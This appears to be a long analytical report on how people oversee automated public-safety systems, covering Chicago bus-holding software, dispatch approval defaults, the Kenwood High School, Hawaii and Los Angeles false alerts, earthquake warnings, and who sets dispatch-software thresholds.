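A supervisor cannot easily check such a calculation, so the researchers added safeguards. The software recommended no hold if the bus would already leave more than 5 minutes late, and it capped very long holds. It also showed the simple rule's answer as a second recommendation, in case the model's answer looked wrong because data were missing or the situation differed from those in training. The simple rule is a good alternative because it needs little data and a supervisor can check it with mental arithmetic.

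Supervisors saw the advice on a phone or tablet. Each approaching bus had a row with its arrival time, how early or late it was, and the recommended hold. After telling a driver to wait, the supervisor pressed "confirm", which recorded the instruction and updated the advice for the buses behind. When a trip had no driver, a clerk at the garage pressed "cancel", and could reverse the cancellation after finding a driver. The software then recalculated the gaps, and supervisors and control-centre staff could see the change without a phone call or radio message.

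The two buttons let staff correct the software's information about the route during their ordinary work. But "confirm" recorded only that the supervisor had given an instruction. Suppose a driver is told to hold for 3 minutes and leaves at once. The next bus is 10 minutes behind, and another follows 9 minutes after that. If the software counts the hold as completed, it calculates a 7-minute gap ahead of the second bus and recommends holding that bus for (9 − 7) / 2 = 1 minute. The actual gap is 10 minutes, so the second bus should not wait at all. Software should treat a confirmed instruction as a plan until position data show that the driver carried it out.

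### What the Chicago pilots achieved

The first pilot ran for five weekdays in October 2022 on route 81, where driver absences were cancelling 15% to 25% of trips. Supervisors adjusted departures from one terminal. The second ran for two weeks in November 2023 on route 66, where supervisors held buses at stops along the way.

| | Route 81, morning | Route 81, evening | Route 66, afternoon and evening |
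|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait in the preceding two weeks | 7.25 minutes | 8.28 minutes | 5.13 minutes |
| Average wait during the pilot | 6.62 minutes | 6.63 minutes | 4.83 minutes |
| Change in wait | −8.7% | −19.9% | −5.8% |
| Change in daily trips | +2.4% | +6.2% | −3.7% |

Nobody randomised the days on which supervisors used the software, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. On route 81 in the evening, 6.2% more trips would alone cut the average wait by roughly 6%. Rodriguez and colleagues compared days with similar numbers of trips and still found shorter waits during the pilot, but the pilot covered only five days.

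Extra staff are harder to rule out as a cause of the improvement. CTA assigned an additional supervisor to route 81 and two supervisors to route 66, where nobody had been applying such measures before. The pilots therefore tested software and extra supervision together, and supervisors using the simple rule on paper might have achieved some of the same benefit. Rodriguez and colleagues expect the extra staff to be unnecessary in the long run. On route 66, however, supervisors had no direct line to drivers and had to meet each bus at the stop, so eliminating that work would require another way to contact drivers.

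The most persuasive result is that waits on route 66 did not improve at stops before the holding stops but were clearly shorter from there to the end of the route. Lighter traffic or better weather would probably have shortened waits along the whole route.

Drivers followed 28 of 80 instructions on route 81 (35%) and 99 of 174 on route 66 (57%). The researchers attribute the higher rate to supervisors enforcing the hold in person, but they also measured compliance differently on the two routes. On route 81, drivers complied if they left within 45 seconds of the instructed time, so a driver who was off by a minute counted as disobeying even if the gaps between buses still improved. On route 66, drivers complied if the bus stayed at the stop unusually long for the number of people getting on and off. The researchers set that threshold so that 10% of buses without instructions exceeded it, which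 means about 17 of the 174 might have counted as compliant even if every driver had ignored the supervisor.

Many of the refusals on route 81 kept buses closer to the timetable. The further an instruction departed from the scheduled time, the less often drivers obeyed it. Among drivers told to leave 3 to 5 minutes early, all those who did not comply left later than instructed, which was closer to the schedule. CTA had told drivers that it would not enforce punctuality during the pilot, but a week's exemption does little to offset a long-standing rule. Some drivers also believed that leaving late would shorten their break at the other end of the route.

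Senior drivers seemed to comply less, although the software may have singled out junior drivers more often because their buses ran less evenly. It matters whether the same people keep refusing. In a simulation cited by Rodriguez and colleagues, holding kept 88% of its maximum benefit when every bus had a 50% chance of complying, but the benefit dropped substantially when certain buses never complied. The Chicago model was trained with drivers who cut holds short, but none who ignored them completely.

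A driver who leaves early is overriding both the software and the supervisor, and may be right. A held bus can block traffic, and some of the stops on route 66 were just before a traffic light, where a waiting bus could miss the green light. If many drivers refuse to wait at one stop, the agency should find out why before it treats the refusals as a discipline problem.

The supervisors also used measures that the software did not recommend. On route 66, they turned eight badly delayed buses round a few stops before the terminal so that the return trips could start on time. The few passengers on board had to get off and wait for the next bus. Most of the turned buses ended up well spaced, though eight cases are too few to measure the benefit. The software showed the supervisors which buses were late, but they could not have turned the buses round if they had only been able to accept or reject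 a hold.

### When nobody responds in time

Dispatch software needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers, whereas a bus leaves if the supervisor does nothing. Buyers do not always specify this rule. COMPASS's *Emergency Dispatch Functional Area*, from a regional planning agency in Idaho, requires centres to dispatch emergency vehicles "under center personnel control". That could mean that a person must approve each dispatch, or only that a person can veto it.

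The better default depends on how often the software is right and what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the share of unanswered proposals that are right, *D* the harm of delaying or losing a right action, and *W* the harm of letting a wrong one go ahead. A veto does less harm than approval when:

*W* / *D* < *p* / (1 − *p*)

If the software is right 90% of the time, acting without approval saves time on average when a wrong action loses less than 9 times as many minutes as a right one saves. Suppose that waiting for approval delays a new ambulance assignment by 3 minutes, while a wrong assignment delays a patient by 8 minutes. The ratio is about 2.7, so the ambulance should go unless someone objects. Now suppose the software proposes diverting a crew already on its way to someone. A right diversion saves 1 minute and a wrong one loses 15. The ratio is 15, so the crew should continue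 unless someone approves the change. One centre can reasonably use different defaults for different actions. These invented figures treat every minute as equally harmful, and a centre would have to give more weight to a minute in a cardiac arrest.

Being able to recall a crew quickly makes a veto safer. If a dispatcher could reverse the wrong diversion after 2 minutes, the crew would lose about 4 minutes instead of 15, and the ratio would fall below 9. But this works only if someone notices the mistake within those 2 minutes, and the default takes effect when the dispatcher is busy with something else.

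A veto period delays right assignments as well as wrong ones, so its length also matters. Suppose the software makes 100 assignments, 10 of them wrong, and each wrong one delays the response by 8 minutes. A 10-second pause before every departure adds about 17 minutes of waiting, so it saves time overall if the dispatcher uses it to catch at least 3 of the 10 errors. A one-minute pause adds 100 minutes, more than the 80 minutes the dispatcher could save by catching every error.

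English ambulance services have tested a change in time limits on a very large scale, though people, not software, made the decisions. The response-time clock used to start no later than 60 seconds into most calls. National Health Executive's *The best response first time* describes how services sent ambulances before they knew what was wrong, or sent several to one patient and then stood down those least likely to arrive first. Recalling ambulances had become routine, and it kept them from other patients.

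NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017) reports the effects of giving call-takers up to 240 seconds to identify the problem in all but the most urgent calls. In the second most urgent category, they identified it within 60 seconds in only 5% of calls, but within 240 seconds in 72%. The clock started a minute later on average for urgent calls, yet the average time from call to arrival did not change, and the longest waits fell. Services were sending fewer unnecessary vehicles, which freed an ambulance or car for another response about 10,000 times a week across England.

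NHS England wrote the paper to win approval for a programme it was already running. A service with many spare ambulances would also gain less from the extra time. The result is still useful for anyone setting a default, because it shows that a fast but wrong dispatch can delay help for other patients. Suspected cardiac arrests kept their immediate response, which is consistent with the formula because delay is most harmful in such cases.

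If the dispatcher does not answer, the system can also ask someone else. In APCO International's list, if a volunteer fire station does not confirm it is responding, a unit from a nearby area goes instead. A dispatch centre could pass an unanswered proposal to a second dispatcher after 15 seconds. This limits the delay without letting the software act alone, but it fails if both people are busy, so the centre still needs a final default. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which is about running computer networks, lists unclear ownership among the reasons human approval fails. The screen should therefore name the person expected to answer.

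The same work warns that repeated requests with little information encourage routine approval. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the idea of "management by consent" to Billings's 1991 work on aircraft automation, and notes that it requires the pilot's involvement and hence some awareness. A dispatcher who presses "Accept" sixty times an hour may have very little awareness. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for controlling robots, includes a setting that asks for approval only in high-risk situations. This would also suit dispatch if the software can recognise those situations reliably.

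Whatever the default, the software should record an expired time limit as "no response". If it records "accepted", the agency's records will show staff approving recommendations they never responded to.

### The cost of overriding

Asking operators to explain each override on a form gives the agency evidence for audits, but makes overriding the software slower than accepting its recommendation.

Suppose accepting a proposed ambulance takes 1 second, choosing another takes 5, and typing a reason for the change takes 10 more. The dispatcher thinks there is an even chance that another ambulance would arrive 20 seconds sooner, and otherwise expects no difference, so switching would save 10 seconds on average. If no reason is required, switching takes only 4 seconds longer than accepting and is worthwhile. If the dispatcher must type a reason before the ambulance is sent, switching takes 14 seconds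 longer, and a dispatcher who cares only about the patient should accept the proposed ambulance, even though it is slower on average.

A hospital trial shows how strongly such obstacles can affect decisions. In 2006 and 2007, researchers in Philadelphia tested an alert for clinicians who ordered warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. For one group, the alert nearly blocked the order, and clinicians usually had to call the pharmacy to override it. According to Penn Medicine, after 57.2% of alerts these clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But a review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients who needed a drug had received it late, although none came to harm.

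The obstacle made clinicians follow the advice more often, sometimes when they should not have. An emergency centre might be right to use a similar barrier for an action that is almost always a mistake, such as cancelling the only ambulance going to an unconscious patient. The dispatcher would still need a quick way past it, because a delay that is tolerable for a prescription could be fatal on an emergency call.

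For ordinary overrides, the operator can record the reason after the vehicle has left. APCO International's list includes a similar approach for late responses, in which software asks the dispatcher for a reason when the incident ends or at the end of the shift. But people forget, and may later give the reason that sounds best. Selecting a reason with one click straight after sending the vehicle is probably a better compromise than typing an account hours later.

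*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) supports short answers. It describes software that advises clinicians on chronic illness, and argues that even 10 seconds of form-filling is intolerable when there are dozens of recommendations an hour. It recommends letting clinicians accept, modify or reject each one in one or two clicks, while the software stores both the original recommendation and the change. The reason is often clear from the change. If dispatchers keep replacing one ambulance with another on the far side of a river, the agency can check for a closed bridge without requiring them to type a reason.

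*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, but doing this for every decision would take a lot of time. A dispatcher who received 60 recommendations an hour and spent 10 seconds explaining each decision would lose 10 minutes of every hour. Asking about a random tenth of decisions would take 1 minute, as would asking about every override if the dispatcher overrode one recommendation in ten.

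Time targets can penalise dispatchers for disagreeing with the software even if it doesn't ask them for a reason. If a centre ranks dispatchers by how quickly they assign a vehicle, spending 15 seconds radioing Ambulance 12 will count against a dispatcher, even if that check gets another crew to the patient 3 minutes sooner. Measuring the time until a suitable crew arrives would give the dispatcher credit for the check.

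## How should an automated alert be checked and withdrawn?

Cancelling an alert does not undo it, because the people who received it may already be sheltering, evacuating or drawing their guns.

| Stage of an alert | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software or a person notices a possible threat | It misses a real threat or flags something harmless |
| Review | Someone judges whether the threat is real | The reviewer lacks information or takes too long |
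| Release | The system sends a message to certain people or an area | The wrong message goes out, or the right one goes to the wrong place |
| Receipt | People read the message | They see an old version and miss the update |
| Action | People respond, and may tell others | They carry on after the sender has cancelled the alert |
| Withdrawal | The sender stops the alert and corrects it | The correction misses some of the people who need it |

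When someone passes on an alert by telephone, the system that issued it cannot cancel the alert for the person who was called. A withdrawal therefore has to reach everyone who received the alert and everyone acting on it, some of whom may never have seen the original.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with friends from football practice. He had just finished a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. Omnilert, software that searches the schools' camera footage for guns, had flagged something in his hand. Minutes later, according to The Baltimore Banner, police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only the bag.

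By then the alert had been void for 17 minutes. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a county police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
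| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Omnilert's monitoring staff had reviewed the image first and forwarded it because, the company said, it closely resembled someone holding a gun. County officials then reviewed it and caught the mistake within about two minutes, but the principal did not know they had.

The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message announcing a cancellation. The principal reported noticing it only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who said they had already cleared the school grounds. A safer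 design would put "Cancelled at 7:06 p.m." across the image, where a worried person is looking.

The officers who came to the school were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. The report did not mention that software had raised the alert or that three officials had dismissed it. Ten of the 15 people who received the Omnilert notification worked for the police department, so the department had the information. But the official timeline lists no check of the alert's status after 7:17. A call-taker at the precinct could have asked whether the report came from Omnilert and, if so, whether the alert was still active.

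The principal could have misunderstood the district's protocol, under which only the school safety department decides whether to call the police and other staff get the notifications "for awareness purposes". Even the district's spokesperson at first told The Baltimore Banner that the principal had followed protocol, and only later clarified that administrators should work directly with the central office. The district told the Inspector General's office that it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records to show this.

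Afterwards, the district retrained administrators and police, reminded school police officers of the after-hours procedure, and told administrators to take concerns directly to senior officials. The Inspector General's office also recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. The changes to the alerts will probably matter more than the training, because someone who fears a shooting may forget a rule from an annual session.

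One option is to send alerts only to security staff, as Charles County, also in Maryland, does with Omnilert. Its security director told The Baltimore Banner that "Principals are not security experts". With this approach, fewer people need to be told if an alert is cancelled. But if the gun is real, the principal learns of it later and may lock the doors later. In Baltimore County the review took about two minutes, so sending principals only the alerts that safety staff had confirmed would add roughly that much delay.

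Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, they want a court to bar the county and its schools from using such software until both have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

### What reviewers filter out

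According to Inspector General figures reported in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required police notification. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce 400 alerts for the district, fewer than 4 of which would require police notification.

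The figures show that reviewers spend nearly all their time on alerts that need no police response, which makes it harder to stay attentive. The students' lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the alerts were false, but the figures do not establish that, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

The figures also don't count the guns the software missed. Omnilert faces another lawsuit, over a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in which a 16-year-old student died. According to Matthews, the complaint alleges that the system was running and failed to identify the attacker's handgun before the first shots. No court has established this. Either way, reviewers can only reject what the software flags, so adding more of them would not help when it misses a gun.

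Gunshot detection raises the same problem with sound. Software picks out possible shots from street microphones, and human reviewers can reclassify them before anyone sends police. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software labels 1,000 sounds as gunshots and 700 of them are. Reviewers dismiss 250, of which 220 really were something else and 30 were gunshots:

| | Before review | After review |
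|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 750 |
| Real gunshots among them | 700 | 670 |
| Share that are real | 70% | 89% |

An audit of only the alerts that reached the police would show a clear improvement but miss the 30 real shots that reviewers dismissed. To detect such errors, the auditor has to listen to a random sample of the dismissed sounds. A sample of 50 from the 250 would contain about six real shots, enough to reveal the problem.

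Even the alerts that reach the police are hard to classify as true or false. If officers find no victim, witness or cartridge case, the sound may have been a firework, or someone may have fired a gun and left. An auditor will overstate the error rate by counting all such alerts as false, and a supplier will understate it by counting as false only the alerts that customers complain about. It is better to report confirmed, disproved and unresolved alerts separately.

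### Hawaii's missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile during what was meant to be a drill. The software sent the alert the officer had selected and did no detection of its own. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the preliminary account from staff of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator.

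The night shift supervisor decided to run an unannounced drill as the day shift arrived. The day supervisor misunderstood the plan and was not there to oversee it. The night supervisor pretended to be the US military's Pacific Command and played a recording over the phone. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but, contrary to the agency's script, also included "this is not a drill". The officer at the alerting terminal later said they had heard only "this is not a drill" and believed the threat was real. The other officers who heard the recording knew it was an exercise.

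The officer picked the live alert from a menu that mixed live and test messages. The software then displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" It displayed the same prompt before a test, and did not show the alert's text again. The officer clicked "yes".

FCC staff could not interview the officer, so they could not judge whether the officer believed a missile was coming or picked the wrong item by accident. The difference matters for the design because a prompt showing the message and the number of people about to receive it would probably catch an accidental selection, but would not stop someone who believed the threat was real.

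A second person could catch both mistakes. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one officer was under the wrong impression. The argument is convincing for Hawaii, but it depends on the second person knowing something the first does not. Working in pairs made no difference to the students in Skitka's experiments. Hawaii now requires two people to activate any missile warning, whether a test or real, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018).

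An alert has to be checked before release because nobody further along can check it. McGinnis reported that most broadcasters and all four national mobile carriers passed the alert on within seconds, and that the system does not allow them to question an alert.

The agency realised its mistake almost at once but took 38 minutes to correct it on the same systems:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | The officer sends the alert |
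| 8:09 a.m. | The agency's director tells the governor that it is false |
| 8:12 a.m. | The agency cancels retransmission |
| 8:20 a.m. | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:27 a.m. | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems |
| 8:30 a.m. | They call FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to check that this is allowed |
| 8:31 a.m. | A manager starts writing the correction |
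| 8:45 a.m. | The correction goes out to phones, television and radio |

The cancellation at 8:12 was a signal for equipment to stop repeating the alert. It did not remove the warning from phones or send an all-clear, so for another 33 minutes people could still read that a missile was coming. The governor could not repost the agency's correction until 8:24 because he didn't know his Twitter password.

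Hawaii officials said that consulting FEMA was one cause of the delay. PBS's *FEMA says Hawaii didn't need approval to retract missile alert* (2018) reports FEMA's response that the state had had the authority to retract alerts since 2012. Wiley's timeline suggests that the call took little time. Getting through took two attempts, and then everyone agreed within 45 seconds. By contrast, staff did not meet to discuss a correction until 20 minutes after the alert, and they took another 14 minutes to write and send it because the agency had no retraction message on file. The agency has since prepared one.

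### The evacuation warning for all of Los Angeles County

Hawaii's two-person rule would probably not have helped Los Angeles County, where staff chose the right message and area. On 9 January 2025 they prepared an evacuation warning for people near the Kenneth Fire, but at 3:56 p.m. it went to the whole county of nearly 10 million residents.

*Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) summarises an inquiry based on responses from the county, the federal agencies and Genasys, the software's supplier. The inquiry found that the software had failed to upload the outline of the evacuation area to the federal channel for phone alerts, and had not warned staff that the outline was missing. Los Angeles County (2025) told Garcia that it knew of nothing obviously wrong on the screen while staff drafted and sent the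 message. A second official checking the same screen would have had no reason to object.

Reviewers therefore need to see what the software is about to transmit, which may differ from what they entered. Genasys has added a warning that appears when an alert is going to the entire county. This is a sensible safeguard if the software determines the area from the outgoing message. If it uses the area the operator selected, the warning would not have appeared on 9 January, because the operator had selected the correct area. The software could also block any message without an outline unless the user deliberately chose the whole county.

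Nobody outside Genasys has publicly confirmed the cause. The company believes a network disruption stopped the upload, but it could not reproduce the error. Garcia's report suggested that the county's independent reviewers look into this explanation. Their review left out the false alert, and one official told KNX News that this was because it covered only two other fires (*L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*).

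The county cancelled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and issued a corrected message 20 minutes later. CBS News' *Company behind incorrect evacuation alert in Los Angeles* reports that some residents got a follow-up telling them to "disregard" the warning. That word alone is risky because people near the Kenneth Fire still needed to heed the original. A correction has to distinguish the people the warning covers from those it doesn't. The county says its follow-up told people outside the immediate fire area that the warning did not apply to them.

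Garcia's report also criticised the first message for being vague about location. Naming a neighbourhood would have let people elsewhere recognise the error for themselves. The county has since added the date and time to its templates, which helps people spot a message that arrives late.

### Late warnings in Altadena

Two days earlier, the county had made the opposite error and warned people too late. The Eaton Fire spread through Altadena on the night of 7 January, and thousands of people in the west of the town got no evacuation order until hours after the first reports of flames there, according to ABC7's *After-action report on LA County January wildfires finds 'series of weaknesses'*. Orders for some neighbourhoods came long after houses had burned down, according to an Associated Press analysis described in WBHM's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources*. The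 Eaton and Palisades fires together killed more than 30 people.

Los Angeles County hired the McChrystal Group, a consulting firm, to review its warnings. According to the county's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*, the reviewers found a series of weaknesses, including outdated policies and inconsistent practices, rather than a "single point of failure". Conditions were also exceptionally bad, with several fires at once, power cuts, and winds that grounded all firefighting aircraft. The firm recommended that the county clarify who is responsible for deciding on evacuation warnings and orders. ABC7 noted that the review did not establish why west Altadena's orders came so late.

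The county says that a request for a warning during a major emergency passes from the commanders at the fire to a county representative beside them, and then to the alert unit, which writes and sends the message. Someone at each step can catch a mistake, but each handover takes time. If the county responded to the Kenneth Fire error by adding another approval to every warning, it could worsen delays like the one in Altadena.

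The FCC's advice avoids this by tying the check to how many people an alert reaches. McGinnis said the agency would recommend a second person's approval for high-impact alerts affecting a significant share of the population. Under this rule, one person could send a warning to a few neighbourhoods, but a message to 10 million people would need a second person's approval. A mistaken warning to a small area does less harm, and people there may have only minutes to leave.

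### Getting the cancellation to everyone

Cancellation was quick in all three false alerts, and people still went on receiving or acting on the warning:

| | Kenwood High School | Hawaii | Los Angeles County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from alert to cancellation | About 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes 47 seconds |
| What followed | Police arrived 19 minutes after the alert | A correction on the same systems after 38 minutes | A corrected message about 20 minutes later, and repeats for days |

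Phone networks repeat alerts so that people who enter the area later also get them. The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026) cites letters from the carriers about their practice in 2021. AT&T repeated a message every minute, Verizon once after a minute, and T-Mobile every five minutes on its newer networks. With those settings, an alert that the sender cancelled after 2 minutes and 47 seconds would have gone out three times on AT&T, twice on Verizon and once on T-Mobile.

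Los Angeles residents kept getting old alerts long after that. Garcia's report attributed these to overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of unique message identifiers. It rejected the explanation the county was first given, that mobile masts were sending stored messages as their power returned. In June 2026 the FCC proposed a universal identification number for alerts, which would make duplicates easier to detect and block. A cancellation could then refer to one particular message, and equipment that later encountered a stored copy could recognise it.

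Stopping the repeats doesn't tell people who have already read the alert that it was false. McGinnis recommended that agencies correct a false alert over the same systems that carried it, as well as by any other available means. Hawaii's posts on Facebook and Twitter reached only people who were looking there. A correction sent over the same system can still miss people who received the alert, because carriers broadcast to the phones in an area, not to a list of people. A driver who got the Los Angeles warning and left the county within 20 minutes would probably have missed the correction, so radio and television are still useful.

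A school district knows who received each alert, so it can ask every recipient to acknowledge a cancellation and telephone those who do not. At Kenwood, the recipient list had 15 names, and 11 minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's report. According to Matthews, the lawsuit alleges that the principal had not acknowledged the cancellation notice. If so, someone could have followed up on the missing acknowledgement.

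People already on their way need to be told separately that the alert has been cancelled. If the precinct's dispatch record had included the alert's number, the software could have shown "cancelled" beside the call, and a dispatcher could have radioed the officers and waited for them to confirm. Police might still visit the school to make sure, but officers who know that three officials examined the image and saw no gun have much less reason to arrive with their weapons drawn.

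### Alerts that leave no time for review

Earthquake warnings have to go out before a person can review them. In December 2025, an automated system warned people of an earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. A reviewer might have stopped that message, but spending even half a minute on each review would make many warnings of real earthquakes useless, because the shaking would arrive first. People can still oversee such a system, but only before and after the alert.

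Before an alert, operators can limit what the software may send, for example by requiring several sensors to agree. Suppose two neighbouring stations each produce ten false signals a year at random times, and the software sends a warning only if both register shaking within 10 seconds of each other. False signals from the two stations would coincide by chance about once in 16,000 years. The rule delays each warning by the few seconds the waves take to travel from one station to the next. The calculation assumes the stations fail independently. If a fault in the central software generates false signals from both at once, the rule gives no protection, so at least one check should run on separate equipment.

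Officials can also decide in advance which errors they will accept. US rules normally require carriers to keep phone alerts within a tenth of a mile of the target area, with some exceptions. In 2019 the FCC let carriers skip this precise targeting for earthquake warnings from the US Geological Survey. More people outside the danger area may therefore get a warning they don't need, which is reasonable if the warning arrives sooner. The FCC is now considering how to make earthquake alerts more noticeable, which would help in a real earthquake but would also make a false alert more frightening.

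The software can keep checking sensors after the alert goes out. If the waves should have reached a city within 20 seconds and none of its sensors has registered movement after 40, the alert was probably false or the earthquake was much smaller than predicted. A correction written in advance could go out within a minute or two, once the person on duty approves it. Requiring approval makes sense here, though it did not for the warning, because a mistaken all-clear could bring people out from under their desks during real shaking.

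Auditors will later need the raw sensor data and the exact version of the software running at the time. Engineers can then add a limit that would have blocked the false alert and replay recordings of past earthquakes through the new version. If the limit also blocks or delays warnings of real earthquakes, the agency can compare that loss with the number of false alerts the limit would prevent, and decide before the next false alert whether to adopt it.

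## Who should control the settings: operators, administrators or suppliers?

When a city sets up dispatch software, someone has to decide what confidence level triggers an alert, which calls the software may answer without a person, and who may switch it off. Most of these seemingly technical settings help some callers but disadvantage others.

| Setting | Example | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
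| Alert threshold | Software flags a call if the probability of cardiac arrest is above 5% | A lower threshold finds more arrests and sends more crews to people who don't need them |
| Weights on outcomes | Chicago's bus model counted delays to passengers at stops and on board | More weight on those on board means shorter holds and less even gaps between buses |
| Calls the software may handle | An AI agent answers a county's non-emergency numbers | A wider range frees more staff, but software will answer more misdirected emergencies |
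| When automation starts | New Orleans's crash tool answers only if every operator is busy | Without this condition, callers would reach software even when a person was free |
| Return to a person | Certain words make the agent transfer the call | A short list misses emergencies, and a long one returns calls the agent could have handled |
| Power to switch off | A shift supervisor, or only a senior manager | If only senior managers can do it, a fault at night may last longer |

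A change that sounds minor can affect many people. Doubling the 200-metre radius of New Orleans's crash tool would quadruple the area it covers and roughly quadruple the number of callers in that area who are ringing about something other than the crash.

### What a lower threshold costs

Consider an invented centre that takes 100,000 calls a year, 700 of them about a cardiac arrest. It sends a full cardiac arrest response whenever the software flags a call, and an administrator is thinking of lowering the threshold:

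| | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests flagged | 560 | 630 |
| Arrests missed by the software | 140 | 70 |
| Needless dispatches | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The lower threshold halves the number of missed arrests but adds 3,000 needless dispatches, or about 43 for each extra arrest flagged. If each one occupies a crew for half an hour, the city loses about four crew-hours a day.

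Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss an arrest than to send a crew needlessly. If missing one is *v* times as bad, and the software's probabilities are accurate, the centre should send the response when:

probability of arrest > 1 / (1 + *v*)

A threshold of 10% therefore implies that a missed arrest is 9 times as bad as a needless dispatch, and a threshold of 2% implies that it is 49 times as bad. Nobody can calculate *v* from call data alone, because it also depends on how many ambulances the city has and how long the city is willing to let other patients wait. *v* may be higher on a quiet night, when crews are idle, than on New Year's Eve. A centre could approve two thresholds in advance and let the shift supervisor switch between them.

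The table also overstates the benefit if dispatchers would have recognised some of these arrests unaided. If they would have recognised 50 of the 70, the lower threshold adds only 20, with 150 needless dispatches for each additional arrest recognised.

The drawbacks of a low threshold are much easier to notice than its benefits. Lowering the threshold would increase needless dispatches from about 3 a day to 11, and crews would complain within a week. The software would also detect about six more cardiac arrests a month, but the centre would learn this only by comparing its calls with hospital records. An administrator who responds to complaints will therefore tend to set the threshold too high. Publishing estimates of needless dispatches and missed cardiac arrests with every proposed change would make that less likely.

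### The case for administrators

Someone has to set the threshold for the whole city, and the best argument for choosing administrators is that they answer to elected officials. A council can question the head of a 911 centre in public, and voters can replace the council, but neither has such power over a software company. Giving administrators control also supports equal treatment, because if each dispatcher chose a threshold, two people with the same symptoms could get different responses depending on who answered the call.

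But a common setting doesn't guarantee equal treatment. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) describes how the city's fire department uses software from Corti, the Danish company whose cardiac arrest alerts Copenhagen tested. Since December 2023, the software has prompted dispatchers to transfer some medical callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, hoped dispatchers would use the line more consistently, but reported last year that they had not. Dispatchers may ignore the prompts, and some probably do so more than others.

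Administrator control also does not ensure that the public has a say. Seattle's fire officials introduced the prompts without a public review, and in 2026 they could not explain how they were measuring success or describe their current contracts with Corti. Yet introducing the prompts was clearly a policy choice, because the usual standards for ambulance arrival do not apply to the nurse line, and callers may wait hours. In 2022, before the prompts began, a woman waited more than ten hours and was later found dead. Her estate is suing.

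Seattle also shows why a city needs its own figures. In its publicity, Corti credited its technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line, but the department later corrected the figure to 32%. Neither figure shows whether the additional callers should have been sent there.

A city that relies on its supplier to change or stop the software has little control over it. A single mistake by the supplier's programmer crashed London's dispatch system in November 1992. Another company may also buy the supplier. Axon, which makes technology for police and the military, bought Prepared, which supplies AI to 911 centres. A county that chose Prepared for its transcription may now face pressure to adopt Axon's other products.

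### Why administrators may choose badly

Operators see the individual cases that go wrong, which administrators see only as part of an average. A call-taker may notice within a week that an AI agent keeps mishandling calls from one nursing home, before the problem appears in a monthly report.

The measures used to judge administrators can also distort their choices. Onondaga County, around Syracuse in New York State, planned to have an AI agent take many of its almost 200,000 non-emergency calls a year. The Onondaga County Legislature's *Public Safety Committee Minutes* (2025) for June list faster answering among the expected benefits. The agent could bring a real benefit by freeing call-takers for emergencies, but the share of calls answered on time can rise even without that benefit. Suppose staff answer 80 of every 100 calls within the target time. If an agent answers 30 instantly, and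 staff still meet the target for 80% of the other 70, the centre's score rises to 86%, although nobody who needs a person reaches one sooner.

An administrator under this pressure may also bar operators from overriding the software, as London's managers did in October 1992 when they ordered staff to use only its allocations.

Operators shouldn't have all the power either. Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, argues in Government Technology's *Analytics with a Side of Discretion* for "documented exceptions", which let health inspectors depart from a rule that doesn't fit the situation if they record what they did and why. In Boston, inspectors' departures from the recommendations did not improve results, which is a reason to check whether the exceptions help.

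### The Onondaga County lawsuit

In October 2026 the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), the union for Onondaga County's dispatchers, sued to stop the county's administrators from using AI to answer certain non-emergency calls, according to *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls* (Moss, 2026). The union mainly argues that state law prohibits transferring government employees' work to AI software, according to *N.Y. dispatcher union sues, alleging AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls* (Police1, 2026).

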